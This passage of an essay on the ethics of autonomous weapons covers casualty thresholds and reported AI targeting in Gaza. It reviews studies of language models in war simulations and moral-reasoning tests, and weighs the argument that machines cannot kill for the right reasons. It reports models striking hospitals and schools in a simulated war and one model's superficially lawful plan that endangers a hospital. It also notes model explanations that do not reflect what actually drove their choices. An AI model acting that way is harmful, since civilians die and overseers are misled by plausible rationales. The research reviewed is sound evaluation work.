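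The legal scholar Louise Doswald-Beck has written that it is impossible to say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając accepts that nobody can defend an exact figure, but argues that reasonable people agree about the extremes. Killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive, and killing one usually isn't. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects numbers altogether, but the programmer must still pick a value between one and a hundred. Haque's rule would help by setting the limit at the highest clearly acceptable figure, which for a tank might be one or two.

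A more practical objection is that military advantage shifts during an operation. Marcus Wagner, another legal scholar, argued that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar installation at a particular moment. Suppose commanders program a weapon to assign tanks a high value because one unit is holding up an advance. Overnight the advance moves to another road. Until somebody changes that value, the weapon's settings will still permit civilian deaths for an advantage that no longer exists.

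Zając replies that every judgement of this kind holds only for a limited time, which commanders can set according to the target. A railway line that supplies the enemy today will probably still do so tomorrow, but a house may stop being the key to a defensive position within an hour. He adds that if no judgement could remain valid after a delay, artillery and torpedoes would be unlawful too, since they also take time to arrive. This answers the objection for short missions. It is less convincing when communications fail, because commanders then cannot send an updated judgement, and such failures are one of the main reasons for using autonomous weapons. Zając points out that pilots out of radio contact also act on old orders, but a pilot can sometimes see that the situation has changed.

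He also concedes that the weapons would probably fail to recognise abandoned vehicles. The ethicist French gives an example of the danger in *War and Technology*. In Somalia in 1992, a US Marine colonel, Michael Campbell, had orders to destroy three tanks near a poor civilian settlement. As his unit approached, the tanks' turrets turned towards it. His men asked to fire first and his superiors urged him to attack, but something made him hesitate. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing in them.

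A weapon programmed with a limit on civilian deaths per tank destroyed would have detected three tanks and perhaps no civilians, so even a limit of zero might not have saved the children. But nearly everyone around Campbell wanted to shoot, so a commander choosing between the weapon and an average crew would have had little reason to expect the crew to do better that morning.

Zając limits his price tags to equipment and wants commanders to assess other important targets one by one. The thresholds reported in Gaza were set for a class of people instead, so they aren't a fair test of his proposal, but they show how far such a number can move. The reported threshold for a junior fighter rose from zero to as many as 20 within days, then fell to half that within a couple of months. Zając warns that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of attacks they favour and to undervalue enemy civilians.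 Software has no preferences of its own, so it removes that bias from the estimate of harm. But the commander's bias remains in the threshold, which the weapon applies to every target in the class.

### Due care and its appearance

The political theorist Emery, in *Probabilities towards death*, criticises treating these decisions as calculations. Emery argues that the United States has come to see its wars as ethical because its technology is advanced, and that this turns moral and political dilemmas into "quantifiable problems". In his account, American decision-making has moved from practical judgement to a "computational techno-ethics". Killing can then appear to meet the duty of due care, which requires real effort to avoid harming civilians, because someone did a calculation.

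The criticism can go too far. An air force that didn't estimate civilian deaths at all would be worse, and planners could use bugsplat to find a safer angle of attack. In Rott's example, too, the estimate helps protect the people next door.

Emery's point is strongest where a number replaces a precaution. The Post reported that without AI, the Israeli army might have telephoned people to ask whether they were at home, which would have been slower but more accurate. Counting phones from a mast produces a percentage and a green light. The file on the strike then looks at least as thorough as before, though the army knows less about who is inside. Ben Daniel (2026) similarly argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombing look like many separate, legally defensible decisions.

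The number also affects the people who use it. French quotes the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who warns that technology gives war "a sense of moral certainty". "Twelve expected deaths, limit fifteen" sounds like a finding, even though the estimate may come from a poor phone count and the limit is somebody's opinion. Planners could make both weaknesses clearer by showing a range, such as 8 to 30 deaths, and naming the person who set the limit.

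Better estimates would not help in every case. One officer in *NAZA* described hundreds of occasions when he knew families were at home for the evening, with the television on or a baby crying, and cleared the strike anyway. When the filmmakers asked him why, he answered, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

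## Language models tested on targeting and moral reasoning

People have to choose the number for a casualty cut-off and write the rules for Arkin's governor. Even if nobody can write down good moral judgement, a machine might learn it from examples. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the obvious candidates, and the US military has been buying them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists contracts from 2024 and 2025 for models that summarise intelligence, run war games and draft plans for commanders.

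A language model picks up what it knows about morality from training, without anyone programming a moral theory into it. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, including court judgments, war memoirs and arguments between strangers. To predict that text well, the model has to pick up which acts people condemn and what reasons they give. The developers then train it to follow instructions and to produce answers that human raters score highly. If somebody asks whether soldiers may shoot a man who is surrendering, it gives the answer, and usually the reasons, that this training made likely. Whatever it has learned about surrender is spread across billions of numbers, not written in code that a lawyer could read. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that until recently researchers expected moral reasoning to require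 either a programmed moral theory or some way of learning values from people's choices. Ordinary training turned out to be enough for "at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning".

### Six nations and a menu of targets

Drinkall tested three models in a simulated air war. A country called Oceana has made a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland, and four other countries must decide how far to get involved. A single model plays all six. On each of 14 simulated days, every country picks up to three actions from a list of 30, then receives a summary of what the others did. Half of the actions are diplomatic or military moves short of an attack. The rest are strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets (a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential area).

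Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through this 30 times each. All three attacked civilian targets.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach rate (simulations with at least one civilian strike) | 66.7% | about 33% | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Strikes on civilian targets count as clear breaches of the principle of distinction. Drinkall treats strikes on dual-use targets as a grey zone because they may be lawful, depending on proportionality and precaution. The models hardly differed on dual-use targets.

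To measure severity, Drinkall gave each kind of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of deaths: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital. One measure averages these values across all the strikes a model chose on such targets. A single strike on a crowded building can dominate this average. Nine bridges and one hospital, for example, would average (9 × 5 + 210) / 10 = 25.5. Llama 3.1 averaged 28.4 and Gemini 2.5 averaged 17.6. Another measure uses the deadliest strike in each simulation to capture the worst a model will do. The values come from three of the deadliest recorded attacks on each kind of target. For hospitals, those attacks killed 60, 100 and 471 people. Drinkall uses the values only to compare models, and they can't support much more than that.

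Based on the table, Gemini 2.5 made 27 civilian strikes (0.90 × 30), all in five simulations, and Llama 3.1 made about 104 in 20 simulations. Both averages are about five strikes per simulation. So the models differed in how often they started attacking civilians, and much less in how many strikes they made once they had started. Retaliation might explain this, but the measures don't separate first strikes from reprisals.

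The civilian strikes also came mostly late in the simulations. Over the first four days, an average of 2.5 per cent of simulations included a civilian strike each day, compared with 25.3 per cent over the last five. For Llama 3.1, the average over the last five days was 47.3 per cent. Asking each model a single question about bombing a hospital would not have revealed this increase.

Poor sensors cannot explain these strikes, because the menu labelled the targets as hospitals. Arkin's governor would have blocked every one of the strikes with a one-line prohibition. In this experiment, learned judgement did worse than a crude rule would have on the cases that such a rule handles well.

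Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were strikes. The standing instructions told the models to treat their decisions as if they affected real lives, but did not mention the laws of war. There were also no human players to compare with the models, and people have been known to bomb cities in simulations with little remorse. The breach rates are therefore a poor guide to what these models would do in a real headquarters, but they do show that a model able to explain why hospitals are protected may still choose to attack one.

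### Plans for 136 battles

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer models a harder task in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, replaced the names of countries and places, and had each model write its own plan of action. Three experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists. Three language models then marked the plans against the checklists, and a majority vote settled each legal question.

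| Model | Legal constraints identified | Compliance with the law | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
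| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Compliance is how often a plan respected a legal constraint when one applied. Even the best model's plans broke the law in about one in twelve such cases. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent and restricted weapons 11 per cent.

The large commercial models mostly went wrong in subtle cases, such as weighing civilian harm against several military aims at once. Some of these "violations" may be disagreements about proportionality, since lawyers don't agree on how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, and the checklists had to pick one standard. The small models' errors were less debatable, as they often ordered strikes on hospitals without any sign in the text that hospitals are protected.

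Another weakness is that all three judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also candidates, so they marked their own plans among others. Li and colleagues checked five possible judges against human experts on 27 scenarios. On average, the judges agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time when they used the checklists and 71.1 per cent without them. That is good enough to separate a score of 92 from one of 31, but probably not to rank the top three.

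Li and colleagues think that models break the law mainly because they fail to notice that it applies, since the models that identified more constraints also complied more. This explanation fits the small models well but not the simulated air war, where the label on the target revealed the answer, so models presumably fail in at least two ways.

Refusals were a poor sign of legal judgement, though Li and colleagues go too far in calling them "completely decoupled" from legal compliance. Across all nine models, those that refused more prompts also tended to comply more (the rank correlation is about 0.85, where 1 would mean identical orderings), largely because the small models did little of either. Among the three commercial models, however, Claude Opus 4.6 refused least and complied most. The pattern by region is stronger evidence. The commercial models all refused scenarios based on the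 Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although Li and colleagues considered those just as violent. Political sensitivity explains this difference better than law does. The refusals also mean that the models recognised the Arab-Israeli cases despite the missing names, so memory of real events may have helped with other answers.

### A lawful-sounding plan beside a hospital

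Li and colleagues print one plan in full, and it is a good example of a superficially correct decision. The scenario follows the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Rebels on the upper floors of an office building have cut the government's supply road. A maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people is behind the building, across a shared courtyard.

DeepSeek-V3.2, playing the government commander, proposed faking a radio order that would set the rebels against each other while tanks and infantry advanced down the road. It barred the tanks from firing at the building, in case it collapsed onto the hospital, and explained how the plan satisfied distinction, proportionality and precaution. But its "best case" included a rebel truck full of fuel and ammunition blowing up in the courtyard, and it told snipers to shoot at the fuel cans on such trucks. DeepSeek wrote that if the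 rebels fired on each other and damaged buildings, "the legal and moral responsibility rests with them".

This plan would pass a checklist of legal terms. To find the fault, a reader has to connect the fuel cans in one paragraph with the courtyard in another and imagine the explosion.

Li and colleagues also criticise DeepSeek for ordering troops to identify a hostile act before firing at armed rebels, some of whom were children. They call this rule paralysing and expect it to get soldiers killed. Others might think it the best part of the plan. The model's score depends on which view the person writing the marking scheme takes.

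### Missing reports and smaller computers

In another part of the study, Li and colleagues removed details from the scenarios or inserted reports that contradicted them. They scored the models' plans from 0 to 1 for tactical quality, which doesn't include legality. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 on the original scenarios, 0.74 when 40 per cent of the details were missing, and 0.48 when credible-sounding reports contradicted 40 per cent of them. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the conflict instead of holding back or asking for clarification.

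That tendency is worrying in a system that has to check whether its inputs are reliable. If a model received both the old database entry for the Minab school and an analyst's note about the new wall, it might just pick one. The finding also undercuts some of the optimism about language models as a safeguard, because a model's ability to suggest "school" helps only if it still does so when the file is marked "naval facility".

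A weapon out of radio contact would also have to carry its model on board. Li and colleagues ran the three small models on a gaming laptop as a stand-in for a weapon's onboard hardware, and compressed them by storing each number in fewer bits. Compressing Qwen3.5-4B from 16 bits to 4 cut its tactical score by about a fifth, from 0.19 to 0.15, and its legal compliance by well over half, from 38.5 to 14.5 per cent. A developer who checked only the tactical score after compression could miss the larger loss in legal compliance. The compressed model still took about 20 seconds per decision, well above the five-second limit Li and colleagues had set for use in battle.

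In the five models with a built-in reasoning mode, turning it on raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average and barely changed tactical quality. Li and colleagues suggest having a model list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. This precaution would be easy to add, though DeepSeek's plan discussed the hospital at some length and still put it at risk.

Newer models have replaced many of those in both studies. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 already had successors when Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer generations since. Newer models would probably comply more often, because compliance in *WARBENCH* rose steeply with general ability. However, the two studies can't be combined to show a trend, because choosing from a menu and writing a plan are different tasks.

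### What a right answer is evidence of

A future model that scored 100 per cent on all 136 scenarios would have excellent moral performance, but it could still lack moral competence, which requires giving those answers for the right reasons. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues drew this distinction for language models in a paper in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that existing tests measure performance, and that people have credited models with moral expertise on the basis of those tests.

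The philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors worry most about what they call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Language models are unusually good at this imitation because they were trained on so many examples. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication that interviewed May, models have more or less memorised the standard moral test questions and experts' comments on them. A correct answer to a famous dilemma might therefore show only that the dilemma was in the model's training data.

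The distinction matters in practice because someone who knows why an answer is right can usually handle a new case, while someone who has memorised it may not. Haas and colleagues think proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well once people use it widely. Even a general with no interest in philosophy of mind therefore has a reason to care about such proof.

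To get around memorisation, they propose cases that no model has been trained on, designed so that the familiar-looking answer is wrong. They also want testers to repeat each case with different wording and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Finally, they want testers to vary the facts one at a time, to check that the verdict on a lie, for example, depends on whether it was part of a surprise party but not on the day it was told.

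A tester could apply this method to targeting by describing a man walking towards a checkpoint with his hands raised, then changing one detail. The model's answer should change if he is now holding a grenade above his head, but not if the checkpoint is north of the village instead of south. If the model spares the man in every version, it has learned to respond to raised hands. It has probably learned something about surrender if it gets all the versions right.

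Haas and colleagues add that moral views differ between cultures, a difference that no test can remove, and suggest that the world may need culturally specific tests. This matters less for war than for most subjects, because nearly all states accept the same basic rules of distinction and proportionality, though they disagree about how to apply them. May doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks that future ones might.

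### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

Most moral tests make the task easier for the model. The person who writes the case leaves out irrelevant details, uses morally loaded words such as "steal" and "betray", and ends with a clear question. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also object that tests concentrate on whether models match human verdicts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

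They therefore asked models to do five things with each case: identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what further information they would want. The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections. Nearly 600 online participants compared answers from six models with answers from ordinary people, two at a time, without an expert's answer to guide them. Every model did at least as well as the people on all five tasks, and some did better.

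The second experiment used 12 new cases, with the loaded language removed and the important facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. This time three of the six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, did worse than ordinary people at identifying which facts mattered. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing those facts. None of the models was significantly worse at explaining its reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the difficulty was mainly in the first step, picking out the right facts.

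The gap was real but not huge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst result, and the statistical estimate implies that participants would still prefer its list of features to the human one about 41 per cent of the time. The human answers were also the best of several for each case, so they set a higher standard than the average person would. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else. Perhaps ordinary people are as good at this as philosophers, or perhaps online participants can't tell better answers from worse ones, which would also make the comparison with models less reliable. The models are old by now, and the cases concerned everyday relationships.

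Still, Kilov and colleagues tested the skill that targeting seems to need most, which is noticing the facts that matter morally. Nobody told the planners at Minab to consider the sports markings, and Colonel Campbell's orders didn't mention that children might be playing in tanks. If a written scenario includes the sentence "there is a school next door", the model doesn't have to notice the school, which is the step that went wrong at Minab.

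Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, studied the reverse problem, models that react to things that don't matter. They put nine models in charge of three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial plant detects a chemical leak and has to choose between intervening at once and waiting for permission. Both choices are defensible, and the researchers marked neither as correct. They worded each case five ways without changing the facts, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times.

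Changing only the wording could reverse a model's decision. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action almost every time under one wording and almost never under another, a difference of 99 percentage points. Rewording shifted eight of the nine models by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. The models responded more sensibly to the stakes, and as the harm increased, most either shifted steadily in one direction or did not change.

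These cases were close calls by design, and a model might be steadier when one answer is clearly right. Several models were almost perfectly consistent on the chemical leak but erratic elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for overall consistency on the leak and 0.21 in a case about disclosing a company's data policy. The study didn't compare the models with people, who are also sensitive to how others describe a choice. But proportionality decisions are often close calls too. If two intelligence officers can report the same facts in different words and get opposite recommendations on a strike from a model, neither recommendation deserves much weight.

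### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A commander may want to judge a model by the reasons it gives. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' reasons match their choices. They gave 13 models six well-known moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and collected more than 600 answers. Other language models sorted the answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for rules, to universal principles.

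Some 86 per cent of the models' answers were in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 per cent for human adults. Model size and prompting made little difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think training has taught models to talk like mature moral thinkers without the development that normally lies behind it.

They also found that some models, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons from the highest stages while choosing actions that fitted lower ones. This pattern, which they call moral decoupling, was in the minority. Across all the models, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated, and the largest models trained for reasoning showed the smallest gaps between the two.

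The evidence for ventriloquism is weaker than the name suggests. Kasat and colleagues admit that the argument may be circular, because developers train models to give principled answers and Kohlberg's top stages reward principled answers. Models also have no childhood, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to pass through the same stages as people. The measure of decoupling is also questionable, because it assigns actions to stages. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons and thought that someone at any stage might either steal the drug or leave it, so it is unclear what it means for an action to belong to a lower stage than the argument for it.

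The underlying worry remains despite these objections. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a model's written reasoning omitted what had changed its answer. The danger in a weapon is that a model could write a careful paragraph about the hospital and then pick the target it would have picked anyway. An officer who reads that paragraph might be more willing to approve the strike than if there had been no explanation. Libert and colleagues' method is a better check than reading the explanation, because a tester can change the stated reason and see whether the decision changes.

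### The evidence that models reason well

Zhu and Lazar think this pessimism has gone too far. Lazar co-wrote both *Discerning What Matters* and *Beyond Verdicts*, so he didn't start out impressed by the models. He and Zhu re-examined MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 dilemmas, each with a list written by philosophers of the points a good analysis should cover. When models wrote free-form answers, even strong ones covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the points.

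Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison is unfair because the philosophers were asked to list everything relevant, while the models were asked to write a coherent answer, and a good essay leaves things out. So they gave the models the philosophers' task on 100 of the dilemmas. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6, 88.0 and 89.0 per cent of the points on the human lists, compared with between 68 and 72 per cent for their free answers.

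The models also raised points that the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar chose another 100 dilemmas because these favoured the human side. Across 11 models, they counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made.

Finally, Zhu and Lazar found problems with the lists themselves. MoReBench told its philosophers to write points general enough that most good answers would meet them, but 44 per cent of the points broke this rule. Some combined two requirements or required a particular phrasing. When a philosopher's point and a model's point said nearly the same thing, the same answers met the model's version 89.4 per cent of the time and the philosopher's 81.4 per cent. After Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the offending points, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a check, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

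The first of these results is the most persuasive. It is strong evidence that current models know which considerations matter in a moral dilemma, at least when someone has written the dilemma out for them. The other two should be discounted somewhat, because many of the extra points were about how to argue, such as presenting both sides fairly, connecting reasons to the conclusion or admitting uncertainty. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the models added 1,448 and the philosophers 1,330. That is close to a draw, which is still impressive against professional philosophers.

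Rewriting the demands in more general terms usually makes them easier to meet, so scores were bound to rise. Zhu and Lazar would reply, fairly, that the original demands were stricter than the benchmark's own rules allowed. But after the change, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9 per cent. A test on which these two models score almost the same is not measuring everything that people want from moral judgement.

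Llama 3.2 3B and Claude Opus 4.6 were tested in both this study and *WARBENCH*. Llama captured 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' points, only 8 percentage points behind Claude, but in the battle scenarios it complied with the law 31.0 per cent of the time, 61 points behind. The comparison is rough because the dilemmas and the marking were different, though it suggests that a model can list the right considerations and make very little use of them when producing a plan. Llama's score on the lists may also have been raised by generic entries, such as "considers everyone affected", which suit almost any dilemma.

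Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could do well at their task and still fail in messier settings, where it has to work out what matters or ignore a misleading description. They also leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. The optimists and the sceptics therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The models encode a great deal of moral knowledge, and their best-evidenced weaknesses are in identifying the relevant facts and applying that knowledge consistently.

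### A test for lethal decisions

None of these studies shows whether a language model has the judgement to choose whom to kill. The studies of moral reasoning did not cover war. Neither Drinkall nor Li and colleagues, who did study war, gave officers the same test, so nobody knows whether 92 per cent compliance is better or worse than officers would achieve. Zhu and Lazar recommend giving humans and models the same task, which is probably the most useful single change researchers could make to studies of targeting.

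The material should also be closer to what a targeting team sees: a database entry with a date, some drone footage, two conflicting reports, and no explicit statement that a hospital is there. Researchers could base some cases on Minab or on Campbell's tanks, changing them enough that the model can't rely on having memorized them. Each case would need some near-copies that change one relevant fact, such as a scout's age, and others that change only the wording. Testers should record what the model orders as well as what it writes, and run the exercise for many rounds, since the civilian strikes in the simulated air war came mostly towards the end. They should test the version that will go into the weapon, after any compression.

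Rare errors would require a very large test. Suppose a model went through all 136 *WARBENCH* scenarios without a single violation. If its true rate of violation were 2.2 per cent, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of doing that:

(1 − 0.022)¹³⁶ ≈ 0.05

So a perfect score would support only the claim that the error rate is below roughly 2 per cent. Testers would need about 3,000 error-free results to show with the same confidence that it is below one in a thousand, and the cases would have to be independent and typical of the war in which the army meant to use the weapon. An enemy would also look for untypical cases. Once fighters learned that a certain radio phrase or roof marking changed the model's decision, the error rate from the test would no longer apply.

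If a model beat experienced officers on such a test, including on the altered cases, it would be very hard to maintain that machines can't exercise the judgement that targeting requires. A critic could still say that the model didn't spare anyone for a moral reason, and no score would settle that question. If the model matched the officers on ordinary cases but did much worse when the wording changed, the critics would have the stronger argument, and commanders would have good reason to keep the model away from weapons, however well it wrote about the law.

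## Whether killing requires a moral reason

An autonomous weapon that made no mistakes would attack only lawful targets, kill no more bystanders than an attack could justify, and hold its fire whenever a good soldier would. Objections about coarse rules, old records and badly chosen thresholds would not apply to it. Some philosophers think something would still be wrong with its killings, because it would not kill for a moral reason. Purves and colleagues gave the best-known version of this argument as the second of two objections in their 2015 paper.

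### The argument from right reasons

The argument has two premises:

1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for reasons at all.
3. So its killings fall short of what just war requires, even when it kills the right people.

Premise 1 extends just war theory's rule that a state must go to war with the right intention, for example to repel an invasion rather than to use the fighting as a chance to seize an oil field. This rule applies to the leaders who start or join a war. Purves and colleagues also apply it to each soldier's acts, citing Augustine and Aquinas, who both cared about a soldier's state of mind when he fights. They also borrow an everyday example, in which giving Mary flowers is generous if done to cheer her up but spiteful if done to make her boyfriend jealous.

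Premise 2 depends on what it means to act for a reason. On one theory, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together move them to act. For example, a soldier wants to protect a village and believes that the man with the mortar is about to shell it. On another theory, the soldier must regard the mortar as counting in favour of shooting. Purves and colleagues think that artificial intelligence cannot act for a reason in either sense.

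This premise is harder to assess now than it was in 2015, because a language model might one day pass every test of moral competence. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins say in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require some form of consciousness. Anyone who uses premise 2 against a weapon built on such a model therefore needs a view about machine consciousness.

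### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

To support premise 1, Purves and colleagues describe two men who kill only legitimate targets. One hates an ethnic group and would like to murder its members, but doesn't expect to get away with it. When a neighbouring state whose people mostly belong to that group invades his country, he joins the army and kills many enemy soldiers out of hatred, while respecting distinction and proportionality.

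The other man is a sociopath who fights in a similar war of self-defence. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason not to do it. He joins up, perhaps because he loves following orders. He obeys the rules, and he is effective because the harm he does leaves him unmoved.

Most readers will feel that something is wrong with sending the racist or the sociopath to war, even though the people they kill are people a good soldier might have killed. The sociopath is the closer match for an autonomous weapon because he acts for no moral reason, while the racist acts for a terrible reason. Purves and colleagues argue that anyone who objects to deploying the sociopath should also object to deploying the weapon.

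The cases are less decisive than they look. In real life we fear such men because of what they might do when nobody is watching, and it's hard to stop expecting this even though the story rules it out. Suppose an army learned after the war that one of its most careful soldiers had been a sociopath. People might think less of him, but it isn't obvious that the families of the enemy soldiers he killed would have a new complaint.

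We also judge people and acts separately. A surgeon who operates only for the fee may be cold, but operating is still the right thing to do. Philosophers say that such an act is right but lacks moral worth. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection can be stated as the claim that autonomous weapons cannot perform morally worthy actions. They then have to explain why killing, unlike surgery, must have moral worth to be permissible. The example of the racist soldier gives them some support, since one could say that he is committing murder under cover of war, but the example of the sociopath gives them less.

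Every army presumably contains a few sociopaths whom its recruiters failed to spot. Purves and colleagues reply that this is regrettable, but very different from a policy of recruiting many of them. They also imagine a state that deploys racist soldiers as official policy and so endorses their motives, which would clearly be worse than having one racist in the ranks. But a state that deploys machines isn't endorsing hatred. It is closer to a state that doesn't care what its soldiers think as long as they attack only lawful targets, and the laws of war are already close to that position.

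### How far the objection goes

Purves and colleagues think that the lack of right reasons always counts strongly against deploying an autonomous weapon, but they don't claim that this objection justifies an absolute ban. They think other considerations can outweigh it. For instance, the weapon might make far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

They illustrate this with an improved landmine that can tell combatants from civilians. Their objection counts against the improved mine but not against an ordinary one, which kills whoever steps on it, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. They accept this result, and add that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement to weigh against the objection. This answer is reasonable, but it is odd that the objection starts to apply only when engineers give a mine the ability to spare people.

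### Whether having no reasons is better than having bad ones

Real soldiers don't always act for good reasons. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that it is morally better to deploy a machine that cannot act for the wrong reason than ordinary soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. He thinks that if reasons are all that matter, only ideal soldiers would be preferable to machines.

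Whether he is right depends on what counts against a killing. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 lawful killings, 90 for good reasons and 10 out of hatred, and machines carry out another 100 for no reason. If only bad reasons count against a killing, the machines do better, with 0 objectionable killings to the soldiers' 10. If the absence of a good reason also counts, the soldiers do better, with 10 to the machines' 100. Purves and colleagues need the second standard, because premise 1 requires good reasons and not merely the absence of bad ones. But two of them later conceded, with Skerker, that the objection "cuts both ways". They wrote that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about wrong reasons would favour replacing them with machines.

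### The reasons of the commander and the designer

A weapon with no reasons of its own might still carry out the decision of someone who has them. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) argues that the chain of command places responsibility on commanders, so it may be enough that they give their orders with the right intention.

The flower example supports him. If a friend sends Mary flowers by courier, the gift is generous even if the courier has never heard of her and cares only about his wages. Purves and colleagues could answer that the courier doesn't choose who gets the flowers. This is a fair point about some orders. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy the tanks in one valley has a reason for attacking those tanks, but if he sends it to find and kill militants in a city, he has a reason for killing militants and the weapon determines who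 counts as one. The broader the order, the less his reason covers the particular person who dies. But the same is true of a gunner who shells a wood because enemy troops are somewhere inside it, and few people think his shelling lacks a moral reason.

Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects both objections in the 2015 paper. As Skerker and colleagues summarise his view, an autonomous weapon makes no genuine decisions. It only carries out conditional orders that people wrote into it, so its designers are responsible for the deaths. They reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who decide to use a weapon, not with its engineers. Otherwise an enemy pilot's victims could lawfully target an elderly engineer who helped design the aircraft 30 years earlier. This is a good reason not to treat designers as combatants, but it doesn't show that their reasons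 are irrelevant. Robillard's account fits Arkin's governor well, since people wrote each of its rules, but fits a trained model less well because nobody wrote down the conditions under which it recommends a strike.

Dombrovszki adds that designers leave out a moral sense on purpose, so that the weapon will follow orders precisely, and that its resemblance to a sociopath is therefore "not a bug, but a feature". This reply is weak, because an army that deliberately recruited sociopaths could say the same about them.

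In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a four-page paper in *Res Publica*, Simpson (2024) also concludes that the argument is unsound.

### Driverless cars

A driverless car may have to swerve towards one pedestrian to avoid five. It doesn't act for moral reasons any more than a weapon does, so premise 1 seems to rule it out too. Purves and colleagues saw this problem and replied that cars have a peaceful purpose, and that they make lethal decisions only rarely, while weapons would make them all the time.

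Dombrovszki thinks neither answer works. Combatants are legitimate targets, so he would count only the killings of noncombatants, which makes the gap between cars and weapons much smaller. Nobody has said how many lethal decisions would be too many. As for purpose, he points out that an army fighting a just war may deploy these weapons to protect innocent people and end the fighting sooner.

His point about frequency seems unfair to Purves and colleagues, because their premise concerns every decision to kill, including lawful ones. His point about purpose is harder to answer. They could say that a weapon succeeds by killing someone, while a car that kills someone has failed at its task. This difference is real and would also explain why almost nobody objects to a ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles. But the pedestrian, unlike most soldiers, has done nothing to put himself at risk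 of attack. If anyone is entitled to have a person with moral understanding decide whether he dies, the pedestrian has at least as good a claim as the soldier.

Purves and colleagues accept that their argument may rule out driverless cars. They say that any artificial intelligence should have to meet a high standard before it makes life-and-death decisions, and that perhaps none could meet it.

### Respect for the person in the sights

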